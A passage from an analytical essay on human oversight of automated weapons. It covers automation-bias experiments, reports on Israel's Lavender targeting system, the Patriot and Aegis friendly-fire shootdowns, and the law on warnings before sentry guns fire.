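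They did so in 23% of the rounds with a suggestion. That figure counts all such rounds, including those in which the suggestion matched their first answer and they had no reason to change it. Since the suggestions were right only half the time, they should have contradicted the participants in about half of the rounds. If nearly all the changes were towards the suggestion, participants switched to the suggested answer in a little under half of the rounds where it contradicted them. That would put them close to the weaker operator in the invented example, although some of their changes corrected mistakes.

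Trained operators might do better. The participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely more than they would have by guessing, so it was often sensible for them to take advice. No lives depended on their answers, either. But the participants could decide on an answer before they heard the machine's, whereas the operator of a sentry gun usually looks at the screen because the software has already raised an alert, which probably makes it harder to disagree.

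Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how people's background in AI affected their reliance on it. In their statistical model, people with the least background changed their answer after the AI's advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it. The drop from 25% to 16% is less certain than the earlier rise because few participants had an extensive background in AI. Three quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest scores were close to 0.9.

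The way the researchers described the AI also affected people's answers. Among those who had done best in practice, about 20% changed their answer when told the AI had been extensively tested, compared with 16% when told it was still in testing. It is reasonable to give more weight to a system that has passed its tests, but a maker's assurance that its gun is highly accurate will also make operators less likely to question it, whether or not the gun performs that well in local conditions.

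Time pressure seems to make people rely more on automation, though it may not change how they approach a problem. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues asked people to assign Tomahawk missiles to missions, with software available to help. Under time pressure, participants used the software significantly more often, but the researchers found no statistically significant change in how they solved the problem. An earlier test of a tool for redirecting Tomahawks in flight found a potential for automation bias, and found that more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance.

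These experiments measured how people respond to advice on a screen. None measured how often a trained operator approves a false alert when approval will fire a real shot, which is the number that matters most for a sentry gun.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The most detailed reports of operator approval failing in a war concern Lavender, a system the Israeli army has used in Gaza to help identify suspected militants. Aircraft or other forces might later attack the people it identifies. The officers who check its output are in much the same position as the operator of a sentry gun, because they have to decide whether software has picked out the right person.

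According to Human Rights Watch, Lavender gives residents of Gaza a score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. It probably learns from data about people the army already suspects, then looks for the same characteristics in everyone else. Those characteristics may include being in a chat group with a suspect or changing phones repeatedly, which many civilians do in a war. Officers reportedly set the score above which the army can mark someone as a target.

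In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. According to TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza*, they said that Lavender had listed 37,000 people. One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target, handling dozens a day, and having "zero added-value as a human" apart from the stamp of approval. A passage quoted in Longreads (2024) states that the 20 seconds were for checking that the target was male. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

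A check like this would catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but for men the chance of approving a false alert would be close to 100%. The record would still show that a human had authorised each attack.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the army uses no AI that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. In a longer statement, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that an analyst must examine the intelligence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also says that the army's rules don't allow analysts to rely on Lavender alone.

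One part of the denial is hard to reconcile with a presentation that the head of AI at Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, had given in February 2023. The officer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said the army had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The rest of the denial doesn't necessarily contradict the six officers, because it describes what the rules require, while they described what people did.

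A later Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted, supports parts of both accounts. Its sources said that vetting a target from Lavender, or from Gospel, a related system that suggests buildings as targets, could take from three minutes to five hours. Even the shortest of these times is much longer than 20 seconds, although practice may have varied between units and between weeks. The sources also said that before the war the army required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that it cut this to one when the war began. In some cases, poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the prediction at all. One source said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male.

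It is unclear how common such checks were. The sources in both investigations are anonymous, and some of the same people may have talked to both. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems. But both investigations describe a check that consisted of confirming the target's sex, and the army's account of its rules doesn't rebut this. At least some approvals early in the war were probably close to automatic.

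In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their June 2026 legal analysis of Lavender, the lawyer Woodcock and the computer scientist Rehak (2026) say that an internal test found an error rate of about 10%, and that when the army had aircraft available but had run out of targets, it lowered the threshold until the software produced enough new ones. If so, the added targets would have been people the software had identified with less confidence, and the error rate for them might have been higher than 10%. Both claims rest on press reports with anonymous sources, but the pressure described in the second could arise in any army. When commanders want a certain number of targets, an analyst who rejects many of them makes that number harder to reach.

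Few people seem to have answered for mistakes. TRT Haber (2026), a Turkish state broadcaster openly hostile to Israel, reports that a further +972 investigation found that the army had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026, after tens of thousands of attacks, and that no senior officer had stood trial. It also reports that the army recorded as a terrorist everyone it killed after an algorithm had flagged them. If that is true, the army's records cannot show how often approvals were wrong, because they would count every wrongful approval as a success.

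### Training, second approvers, delays and independent sensors

Training is the cheapest remedy for automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report on car, aviation and air defence incidents, concludes that training, design and procedures can all reduce it. But its aviation cases show that interface design can contribute to the bias even in highly trained pilots. Horowitz and Kahn's results also suggest that a little training could be worse than none, if the pattern they found for general knowledge of AI holds for training on a particular weapon.

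Training would probably help more if it showed operators the gun's actual mistakes. An army could also insert recorded false alerts into an operator's ordinary shift, with the firing circuit disconnected, and count how many the operator approves. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. The army's test would supply the missing number in the formula and keep reminding operators that the machine can be wrong.

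How much a second approver reduces wrongful approvals depends on whether the two operators tend to make the same mistakes. If each approves 10% of false alerts and their errors are independent, both will approve only 1%. In the invented example, wrongful approvals would fall from 2 to 0.2. The pair would also miss more attackers. If each operator recognised 90% of the hostile people, they would agree on only 81%. But the errors of two people who look at the same picture are unlikely to be independent. If the second operator accepted 80% of the first one's mistakes, wrongful approvals would fall only to 1.6.

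Knowing what a colleague has decided probably makes this worse. In the aircraft experiment, the most persuasive adviser was the human analyst with extensive testing and training. Participants changed their answers about 24% of the time after this analyst's advice, however well they had done in practice. The SGR-A1 reportedly needs both an operator and a commander, which protects people better if the commander judges the picture before hearing the operator's opinion. Layers of approval can also lose their value in a bureaucracy. According to the NZ Herald article, senior Israeli commanders received intelligence without being told whether an analyst or an algorithm had produced it, so they could not know which findings needed a closer look.

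Making the operator wait before approving a shot makes sense at a border, where somebody on foot may take several minutes to come within range, but it is useless against a drone that will arrive in seven seconds. Even at a border, the delay helps only if the operator learns something during it. In two minutes, the person may turn back, respond to a loudspeaker or come close enough to identify, and the operator may reach a patrol by radio. An operator who looks at the same blurred image for two minutes will probably reach the same decision. A better use of the time would be to have operators record their own judgement before the software shows them what type of threat it has found, as in the aircraft experiment.

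Independent sensors address shared mistakes more directly. A second camera at a different angle might show that an apparent rifle is a hoe, and radar can track movement through fog that an ordinary camera can't see through. If the second sensor wrongly confirmed only a tenth of the false alerts in the example, the operator would face two of them instead of 20. But two sensors that can only detect a person's presence can't distinguish a farmer from an infiltrator. That requires independent evidence of who the person is, which will often have to come from a patrol, a local liaison officer or the person's own answer to a challenge.

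The Israeli requirement for two pieces of human intelligence was a rule of this kind. It gave the people approving targets some evidence that did not come from Lavender. If the Post's sources are right, the army reduced this to one piece at the start of the war, when the number of targets was rising fastest and the extra evidence would have been most useful.

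## Supervision with the power to stop: evidence from air defence

Since around 1980, armies and navies have used some air defence weapons that fire by themselves while a person watches and can stop them. They adopted these weapons because missiles were arriving too quickly for an operator to approve each shot. Some of the weapons have protected troops from missile attack, but some have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft. The inquiries into those mistakes provide unusually detailed evidence on how well people supervise a weapon.

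### What the supervisor sees and can stop

Patriot is an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its software classifies each object the radar detects, using features such as flight path and point of origin, and shows it as a symbol on a screen. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and later studied why its crews had fired at friendly aircraft. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement.

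A Patriot crew can halt an engagement before launch or abort a missile in flight. It can also put the launchers on standby, so that the software still picks targets but cannot fire at them. But automatic mode gives operators few ways to influence which targets the software chooses, and Hawley calls it "mostly an all-or-none operating mode".

A gun is harder to stop, because its supervisor can't recall rounds already fired. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun, is a last line of defence for ships and bases against incoming missiles. Its supervisor can only cut a burst short, and the same would be true of a sentry gun. Bode and Watts report that Phalanx has an automatic mode that works within preset limits. They also quote a 2014 answer to Parliament in which the British government said that a human must authorise its fire. These statements can both be true if British crews didn't use the automatic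 mode.

Aegis, the US Navy's combat system, links a ship's radar, command centre and weapons, and can run automatically in some circumstances. Its current radar can reportedly track more than a hundred targets at once, so the supervisor may have to find one doubtful symbol on a crowded screen. Each symbol shows only what the software has concluded about an object. Thales, which makes the Crotale air defence system, says that crews can tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone with an infrared camera, but not with radar alone.

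### How much time the supervisor has

The longest time that a person could have to decide is:

time to decide = distance ÷ closing speed − detection time − classification time − interceptor's flight time

Suppose a ship first detects a missile 6 km away, approaching at 300 metres a second. The missile will arrive in 20 seconds. If we assume, for illustration, that the radar needs 3 seconds to confirm the track, the software 3 to classify it and the interceptor 4 to reach the missile, a person has 10 seconds left. If the ship must destroy the missile at least 1.5 km away to avoid the debris, the person has only 5.

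| What is approaching | First detected at | Closing speed | Time to arrival | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 6 km | 300 m/s | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Missile twice as fast | 6 km | 600 m/s | 10 seconds | None |
| Missile detected twice as far away | 12 km | 300 m/s | 40 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Person on foot | 2.5 km | 5 km/h | 30 minutes | Almost 30 minutes |

Doubling the missile's speed would leave the supervisor no time to decide, because the other steps take as long as before. Doubling the detection range would triple the decision time, so a better radar or a lookout further forward may give the supervisor more time than faster software would. If five missiles arrived at once, the supervisor would have only two seconds for each decision.

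In automatic mode, the supervisor may get much less time than the formula allows, because the weapon doesn't have to wait until the last safe moment to fire. Bode and Watts found that several short-range systems, including the Crotale and the Dutch-made Goalkeeper, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. In that time, the supervisor has to notice the target, judge it and press stop, and for part of it the software is still identifying the object. Designers could make the weapon wait until the last safe moment. Otherwise, the machine's speed determines how long the supervisor has, even when the target is moving slowly.

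### Does the argument from speed apply to people on foot?

Missiles, like the drones attacking Kyiv, leave little time to decide and are very probably hostile. A person walking towards a fence normally leaves more time and is less likely to be hostile. The walk takes half an hour, but a gun that responds in six seconds could shoot the person as soon as they were in range, leaving almost all of that time unused.

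The guards would sometimes have less time. Fog might hide an attacker until they were 600 metres away, and a rifle might make them dangerous at 500. Walking that 100 metres would take 72 seconds, and running it about 20. That is a short time to identify somebody, but still longer than in the missile example.

The risk of a mass attack is a better argument for automatic fire, and Velez-Green makes it for the Korean border. If 200 people approached together and one operator had half an hour to judge them all, that would allow nine seconds per person, roughly as long as for the missile. But half an hour is long enough to call in more operators or wake the garrison. If the attackers have already opened fire, the guards have much less doubt that they are hostile. The risk of a mass attack may justify keeping an automatic mode in reserve, but not leaving it on during an ordinary night.

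Patriot's history suggests that automatic mode may be hard to keep in reserve. Engineers took the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit and commanders would accept very high risks. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. When the US Army introduced it in 1984, the Army told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to control step by step.

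According to Hawley, the Army came out of that war overconfident in Patriot. Officially, Patriot destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, although Bode and Watts cite a congressional report that put the figure below 9%. The Army then staffed the system with less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the dangers of relying on automation in air defence, but says the system's developers and trainers ignored the argument.

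### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their radar screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The Patriot system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired, killing both airmen.

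The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about. Patriot's definition of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to cover types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft were using.

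The board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. It thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, since the aircraft's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time teaching them to recognise false alarms. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different intervals. The board's seems more reliable, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. If it is right, the crew had some time to question the symbol but little information to help them do so.

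The board also lists "autonomous" operation among the contributory factors, by which it means that the battery was working without proper contact with its headquarters. According to the summary, the crew launched the missile, so they seem to have approved a wrong target rather than failed to stop the system from engaging one. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. It found no negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

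After the loss of the Tornado, Hawley reports, commanders left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby as a safeguard, apparently so that they could check a target before anything fired. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to "bring your launchers to ready". The director meant only to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which meant that their launchers would fire once they were ready.

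The interceptor followed the false track and then began searching with its own seeker. It found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The standby safeguard failed because one order both prepared the launchers and removed the last barrier to firing. A sentry gun could have the same flaw. If an officer leaves the gun in automatic mode and relies on a safety catch to stop it firing, the order to release the catch may also be the order to shoot. The design in the patent described earlier avoids this by requiring separate approval for each target after the operator has enabled the system.

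Accounts of who was at fault differ. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it thought there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and says that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that a military investigation found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. The published summary didn't explain how. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted and that it took more than 20 months to release the findings.

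Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that there was no reason to fire at any aircraft while Iraq's air force was grounded. People had this information, which the software lacked, but it would have helped only if someone had doubted the classification, because both crews thought they were firing at missiles.

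### How good was Patriot's record?

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. No one knows how many people those missiles would otherwise have killed, but it could easily have been more than the three who died in the two aircraft.

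Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same period, so the two mistaken shootdowns amount to one in every 20,500 sorties. But they were also two of only 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18%. That share is so high because harmless targets vastly outnumbered hostile ones. The Defense Science Board thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not skies full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

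An Army briefing went further and advised crews to operate Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the field, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for crews to ask permission. No more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody found out how much the restriction would have weakened the defence. A border post could impose the same rule on its gun with much less loss of protection, because a guard usually has time to phone for permission before someone on foot arrives.

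### Iran Air 655 and the misreading of a working system

People can also make a fatal mistake when the machine's data are correct. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had just left an airport that military aircraft also used, and the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain gave the order to fire four minutes after the aircraft first appeared on radar.

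Aegis correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew told the captain it was descending. Bode and Watts trace this error partly to the display. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. The captain didn't know about the change, and a senior officer who could have checked the altitude didn't. The Pentagon's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress had probably contributed to the crew's errors.

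A nearby frigate, USS Sides, received the same radar data over a link. Its captain held fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter, so the data were evidently good enough for a better decision. But the captain of the Vincennes had reason to fear waiting. A year earlier, the crew of USS Stark had watched an Iraqi jet for an hour without firing, and the jet's missiles killed 37 of them. The Navy then gave its captains more freedom to shoot first.

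Aegis could not determine what type of aircraft it was tracking, and the Pentagon's investigators considered that a matter for human judgement. Automatic fire would have removed the people who misread the screen, but to avoid this disaster the ship would still have needed some way to tell an airliner from a fighter.

### Has automation emptied the supervisor's role?

Bode and Watts argue that these cases are part of a long-term trend. They catalogued 28 air defence systems, used by at least 60 countries, and examined how each had changed through successive upgrades. They conclude that software has gradually taken over so many tasks that operators now passively supervise systems they once actively controlled. Operators have almost nothing to do most of the time, but in an emergency they face the impossibly hard task of suddenly understanding both the situation and the logic behind the system's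 output. In Bode and Watts's view, states have come to treat this as an acceptable form of human control without openly deciding to do so.

Hawley's experience supports much of this. He writes that American air defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Officials would say a system met the requirement even if human control meant little more than "having a warm body" at the console.

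The evidence for a general trend is weaker than the evidence about Patriot. Bode and Watts had to rely on public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, which often describe what a system can do rather than how crews use it. Their detailed cases are all disasters. When a supervisor stops a wrong shot, there is no wreckage, so nobody knows how often this happens. In some of these cases, people appear to have fired the weapon themselves. Bode and Watts think this is probably what happened in January 2020, when an Iranian crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran and killed 176 people. That crew was expecting cruise missiles, couldn't get through to its superiors, and had about ten seconds to interpret its radar.

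These cases therefore show that supervising an automatic weapon and approving each shot can fail for the same reasons, such as poor information, too little time and training that discourages doubt. They don't show that supervision is more dangerous. Bode and Watts would reply that automation makes all of these problems worse, even when a person pulls the trigger, because it determines what that person sees. The experiments on automation bias support that view.

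Despite his criticisms, Hawley would keep automatic modes. Many ballistic missiles arriving at once could overwhelm operators who insist on controlling each engagement, and people could die because the operators trusted the machine too little. He wants crews to learn from experience in which situations the system is unreliable, practise on difficult cases for much longer, and have a say in the design while engineers can still change it.

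It is less clear whether such reforms work. After shooting down Flight 655, the Navy spent seven years on research and redesigned parts of the Aegis display. After 2003, the Army began teaching Patriot crews to question the software's classifications and planned a larger command centre, so that the decision to fire would no longer rest with two people in a van. But when the Army tested new Patriot software and a version of this centre in 2006, Hawley found that simulated friendly-fire incidents were still far too frequent. The soldiers in the test had not reached their training goals, so the results are weak evidence of what a well-trained crew could do, though they do show how hard it was for the Army to train one, even after two shootdowns and several inquiries. By 2017, training times had barely increased, and Hawley reported that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when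 events departed from the script.

Mistakes have continued in combat too. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Both crew members of the downed jet survived. The Navy blamed too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" among the cruiser's crew and poor cohesion across the group of ships, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es, according to the Associated Press' *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after ‘incorrect targeting’ by another US aircraft* (2026). Neither article reports whether the weapons were in automatic mode.

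A sentry gun's supervisor would probably find it even harder to stay alert than a Patriot crew does. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and a guard might watch an empty fence for months. Training can reduce lapses in attention but won't eliminate them. During a lapse, a gun that needs approval to fire may let an intruder through, while a gun that fires unless vetoed may shoot a harmless person. A ship's crew under missile attack may have to accept the risk of a wrong shot because they have only seconds to respond, but border guards who can see people coming for half an hour rarely have to.

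## Warnings before firing

Guards who can watch someone approach for half an hour have time to warn them. If a farmer hears a loudspeaker and goes home, the operator never has to judge whether the farmer is dangerous. A person who keeps coming after the warning gives the operator evidence that the camera alone could not provide, although it is easy to misread.

### What the person hears and sees

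When Simon Parkin visited DoDAAM's test site, a vehicle moved into the Super aEgis II's view and a loudspeaker called out in Korean, "Turn back or we will shoot." The engineers flinched, so the software had probably issued the warning without them. According to Parkin's 2015 BBC article, the voice carries 3 km, and at that distance a person would hear it almost nine seconds late. An operator can also set a virtual perimeter so that the gun detects only what moves inside it. If detection triggers the warning, the operator's choice of perimeter also determines who is warned.

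The SGR-A1's warning can take the form of a challenge. Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot* describes a system that uses voice recognition and an access code to try to identify anyone it detects. This might save a South Korean soldier who strayed off a patrol route, but a North Korean soldier trying to defect wouldn't know the code.

The manufacturer's brochure, Samsung Techwin's *Samsung SGR Series*, advertises spotlights and an acoustic device that can play spoken warnings or a very loud alarm to "suppress" people. IFSEC Global's *Samsung Techwin’s latest* reports that the alarm can make intruders nauseous and cause them to drop to the ground. Someone in that state can't obey an order to turn back, so an operator who uses the alarm too early may make the warning useless.

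Some warnings are visual. The Jaguar, an Israeli border robot with a machine gun, has powerful headlights as well as a loudspeaker, according to The Defense Post. StrategyPage's *Iron Man Is Jewish* (2008) describes how armour hides the gun on the Sentry Tech towers until an operator opens the top and raises it. Anyone who sees this may take it as a warning. Other alarms are for soldiers rather than the intruder. Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) describes a control room near the Gaza fence where a soldier uses a red diamond on the screen to mark anyone who comes too close. A siren then alerts the other soldiers in the room.

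Unlike these other warnings, a warning shot requires the gun to be ready to fire. By then the operator has entered any password and closed any arming switch, so fewer steps remain before the gun can fire at the person.

### What the operator or the software must recognise next

| What the person does | What the sensors may show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Retreats | The person moves away from the gun | The safest path out may first lead sideways or closer |
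| Surrenders | Raised arms or a dropped weapon | Signals vary, and an attacker can fake them |
| Collapses from injury or illness | A warm shape that stays where it is | It looks like somebody taking cover |
| Gets confused | The person stops, wanders or comes closer to hear | It looks like defiance |

Software can easily measure whether a person is retreating, since it already tracks their position. But under a rule such as "fire if the target has not left within 30 seconds", the weapon would fire on a wounded person who could not walk.

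Recognising surrender is harder than detecting a person. A 2007 photograph published by Human Rights Watch shows the SGR-A1 in a test with a soldier playing a surrendering enemy. That soldier presumably knew which gesture to make and stood where the camera could see it. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, gives two reasons why real cases are more difficult. The software has to identify what people are doing, even through smoke or fog and in bad light. It also has to infer their intentions, because the signals for surrender differ between countries and between types of unit.

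Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, expected these problems to last for perhaps several decades. Computer vision has improved greatly since 2015, so the first is probably much smaller now. The second remains, partly because people can feign surrender. If a weapon always spares people who raise their hands, attackers can raise theirs until it moves on and then resume fighting. This is less of a problem for a sentry gun, which stays in place and can keep watching until a patrol takes the person prisoner, but without a patrol nobody can accept the surrender.

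It is also unclear how reliable the software would have to be. Sparrow distinguishes three standards: matching what soldiers actually achieve, matching soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or coming close to perfection. Even the lowest standard would save lives if the gun replaced careless guards. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) is more optimistic and argues that today's autonomous weapons, despite real limitations, are a step towards less brutal warfare. Even if that is true of wars in general, a particular gun may still be unable to recognise a person who has surrendered.

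If a human had to approve every shot, the job of recognising surrender would fall to someone better than the weapon at reading intentions. Sparrow objects that the weapon would then lose its speed and its ability to work without communications. Those losses matter much less for a gun on a border fence than for a drone behind enemy lines.

### What the law requires

International rules on warnings before firing differ between war and policing, and both sets of rules have exceptions. One of DoDAAM's engineers therefore overstated the law when telling Parkin that it requires a warning before any firing.

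The main rule in war is Article 57(2)(c) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. It requires "effective advance warning" of attacks that may affect the civilian population, unless circumstances do not permit. *Warning Civilians Prior to Attack under International Law* (Sharvit Baruch and Neuman, 2011) traces the rule to nineteenth-century codes on bombardment. The American Lieber Code of the 1860s already included an exception for when commanders needed surprise. Military manuals disagree about how much detail a warning needs. The British manual requires warnings to be timely, specific and comprehensive enough for civilians to take shelter or leave. A US Army handbook accepts general broadcasts and leaflets.

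This rule mainly protects bystanders, such as people who live next to an arms depot. It does little for the person being targeted, because the law of armed conflict generally allows an attack without warning on an enemy soldier who is still fighting, and a warning does not make it lawful to deliberately shoot at a civilian who is taking no part in the fighting.

Soldiers also stop being lawful targets once they are out of the fight. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) lists those who are in the enemy's power, those left defenceless by wounds, sickness or unconsciousness, and those who have clearly expressed an intention to surrender. But under the passage of the Protocol that Sparrow quotes, surrendering soldiers keep this protection only if they abstain from hostile acts and do not try to escape. A recorded order to turn back is therefore a problem, because a soldier who raises both hands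 and then obeys the loudspeaker may look like one who is running away.

The policing standard is stricter. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990) allow officers to use firearms against people only to counter a grave threat of death or serious injury, and only if less extreme means are insufficient. Officers may intentionally kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. Before firing, they must identify themselves, give a clear warning that they intend to shoot, and leave enough time for the person to respond. They may skip the warning if it would put them unduly at risk, endanger others or be clearly pointless. Afterwards, they must get medical aid to the injured as soon as possible, which an automated gun on a tower cannot do.

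The Principles are not a treaty, but the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life* notes that many people regard the Principles' key norms as binding international law.

Border guarding in peacetime falls under this standard because the law of armed conflict applies only during an armed conflict. In peacetime, somebody who climbs a border fence is at most suspected of an offence, and stopping them is police work. The standard still applies when soldiers guard the fence, because the Principles cover military authorities that exercise police powers.

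The classification is harder in occupied or disputed territory. A United Nations commission of inquiry applied the policing standard to the Israeli operations it examined in the West Bank and the rules on hostilities to those in Gaza. Israel has used remote-controlled guns in both territories. Residents of the Al Arub camp in the West Bank said turrets had repeatedly drenched their homes in gas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022). On the commission's reading, an operator might have to follow different rules for firing similar guns in the West Bank and in Gaza.

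### A person 500 metres from the gun

A person who crosses a marked line 500 metres from a sentry gun and keeps walking towards it at 5 km/h would take six minutes to reach it. A warning from the gun's loudspeaker would reach them in about a second and a half, leaving time to repeat it in several languages, turn on a searchlight and call a patrol.

People may still not turn back after a warning. A deaf person won't hear the loudspeaker, and someone who speaks another language may come closer to make out the words. A parent carrying a child can't easily raise both arms, and on a heat camera the two may merge into one odd shape. Any of these people may look like an attacker deliberately ignoring the warning.

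To illustrate how much an operator can conclude from this, suppose that 200 people cross the line in a year and 10 of them are hostile. The loudspeaker turns back 90% of the harmless people and 20% of the hostile ones.

| Stage | Harmless people still approaching | Hostile people still approaching | Share who are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 190 | 10 | 95% |
| After the loudspeaker | 19 | 8 | 70% |
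| After a searchlight as well | 4 | 7 | 36% |

The loudspeaker warning prompts 171 harmless people to go home. Someone who keeps walking has a 30% chance of being hostile, up from 5% before the warning, so most of those who continue are still harmless. The searchlight helps because it reaches people the loudspeaker missed. Playing the same recording again would help much less, since a deaf person wouldn't hear it the second time either.

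The warning does not settle whether firing is lawful. Under the policing standard, an unarmed person half a kilometre away does not threaten anyone's life, so the guards may not shoot and should send a patrol. In an armed conflict, the operator must still decide whether the person is a combatant, and Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat people as civilians in case of doubt. Even if the adult turns out to be a fighter, the child is still a civilian whom the operator has to consider.

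### Does a warning shift responsibility to the intruder?

Armies often explain a shooting by saying that the person ignored a warning. JNS's *IDF neutralizes threat near troops in northern Gaza* reports a typical case, in which the Israeli army said that a suspect kept advancing after warning shots and that its soldiers fired to remove an immediate threat. In August 2026, Israel warned Gaza's residents to stay away from the "yellow line", which has marked the edge of the Israeli-held zone since the October 2025 truce. It also accused Hamas of deliberately pushing civilians towards the line, according to Kempinski's *COGAT's unusual warning to Gazans* (2026).

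The argument has some merit. People who understand a warning and carry on have knowingly taken a risk, and a group that sends civilians into danger bears some of the blame if they die. Sharvit Baruch and Neuman discuss a precedent from 1999, when NATO bombed the state television building in Belgrade. Yugoslav officials had apparently been warned 11 days earlier. A report to the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal concluded that the officials' knowledge might make them partly responsible for the civilian deaths, but did not free NATO from its duty to warn civilians. Critics replied that, 11 days after the warning, nobody still took the threat seriously.

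That precedent doesn't help much with sentry guns. Under it, officials who knew about the attack shared the blame, but the people who died in the building did not. It also concerned civilians inside a target, whereas a sentry gun targets the person who crosses a line.

The argument also depends on people knowing where the line is. The Straits Times' *UN raises alarm over Israel's killings of Gazans near armistice line* reports that Israel marked the yellow line with spaced-out concrete blocks and has often moved them. The UN human rights office verified 453 killings, by all kinds of weapons, between the truce and 5 February 2026. Of those killed, 152 were near the line, including 35 children. Israel says its fire near the line is meant to stop militant threats.

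Walking across a line is not taking part in hostilities, even if the line is perfectly marked. In a statement on ReliefWeb, the UN human rights office said that targeting civilians solely for being close to the army's positions would be a war crime. A warning can make an intruder partly to blame for the danger, but the gun's operators still have a duty to establish who the intruder is.

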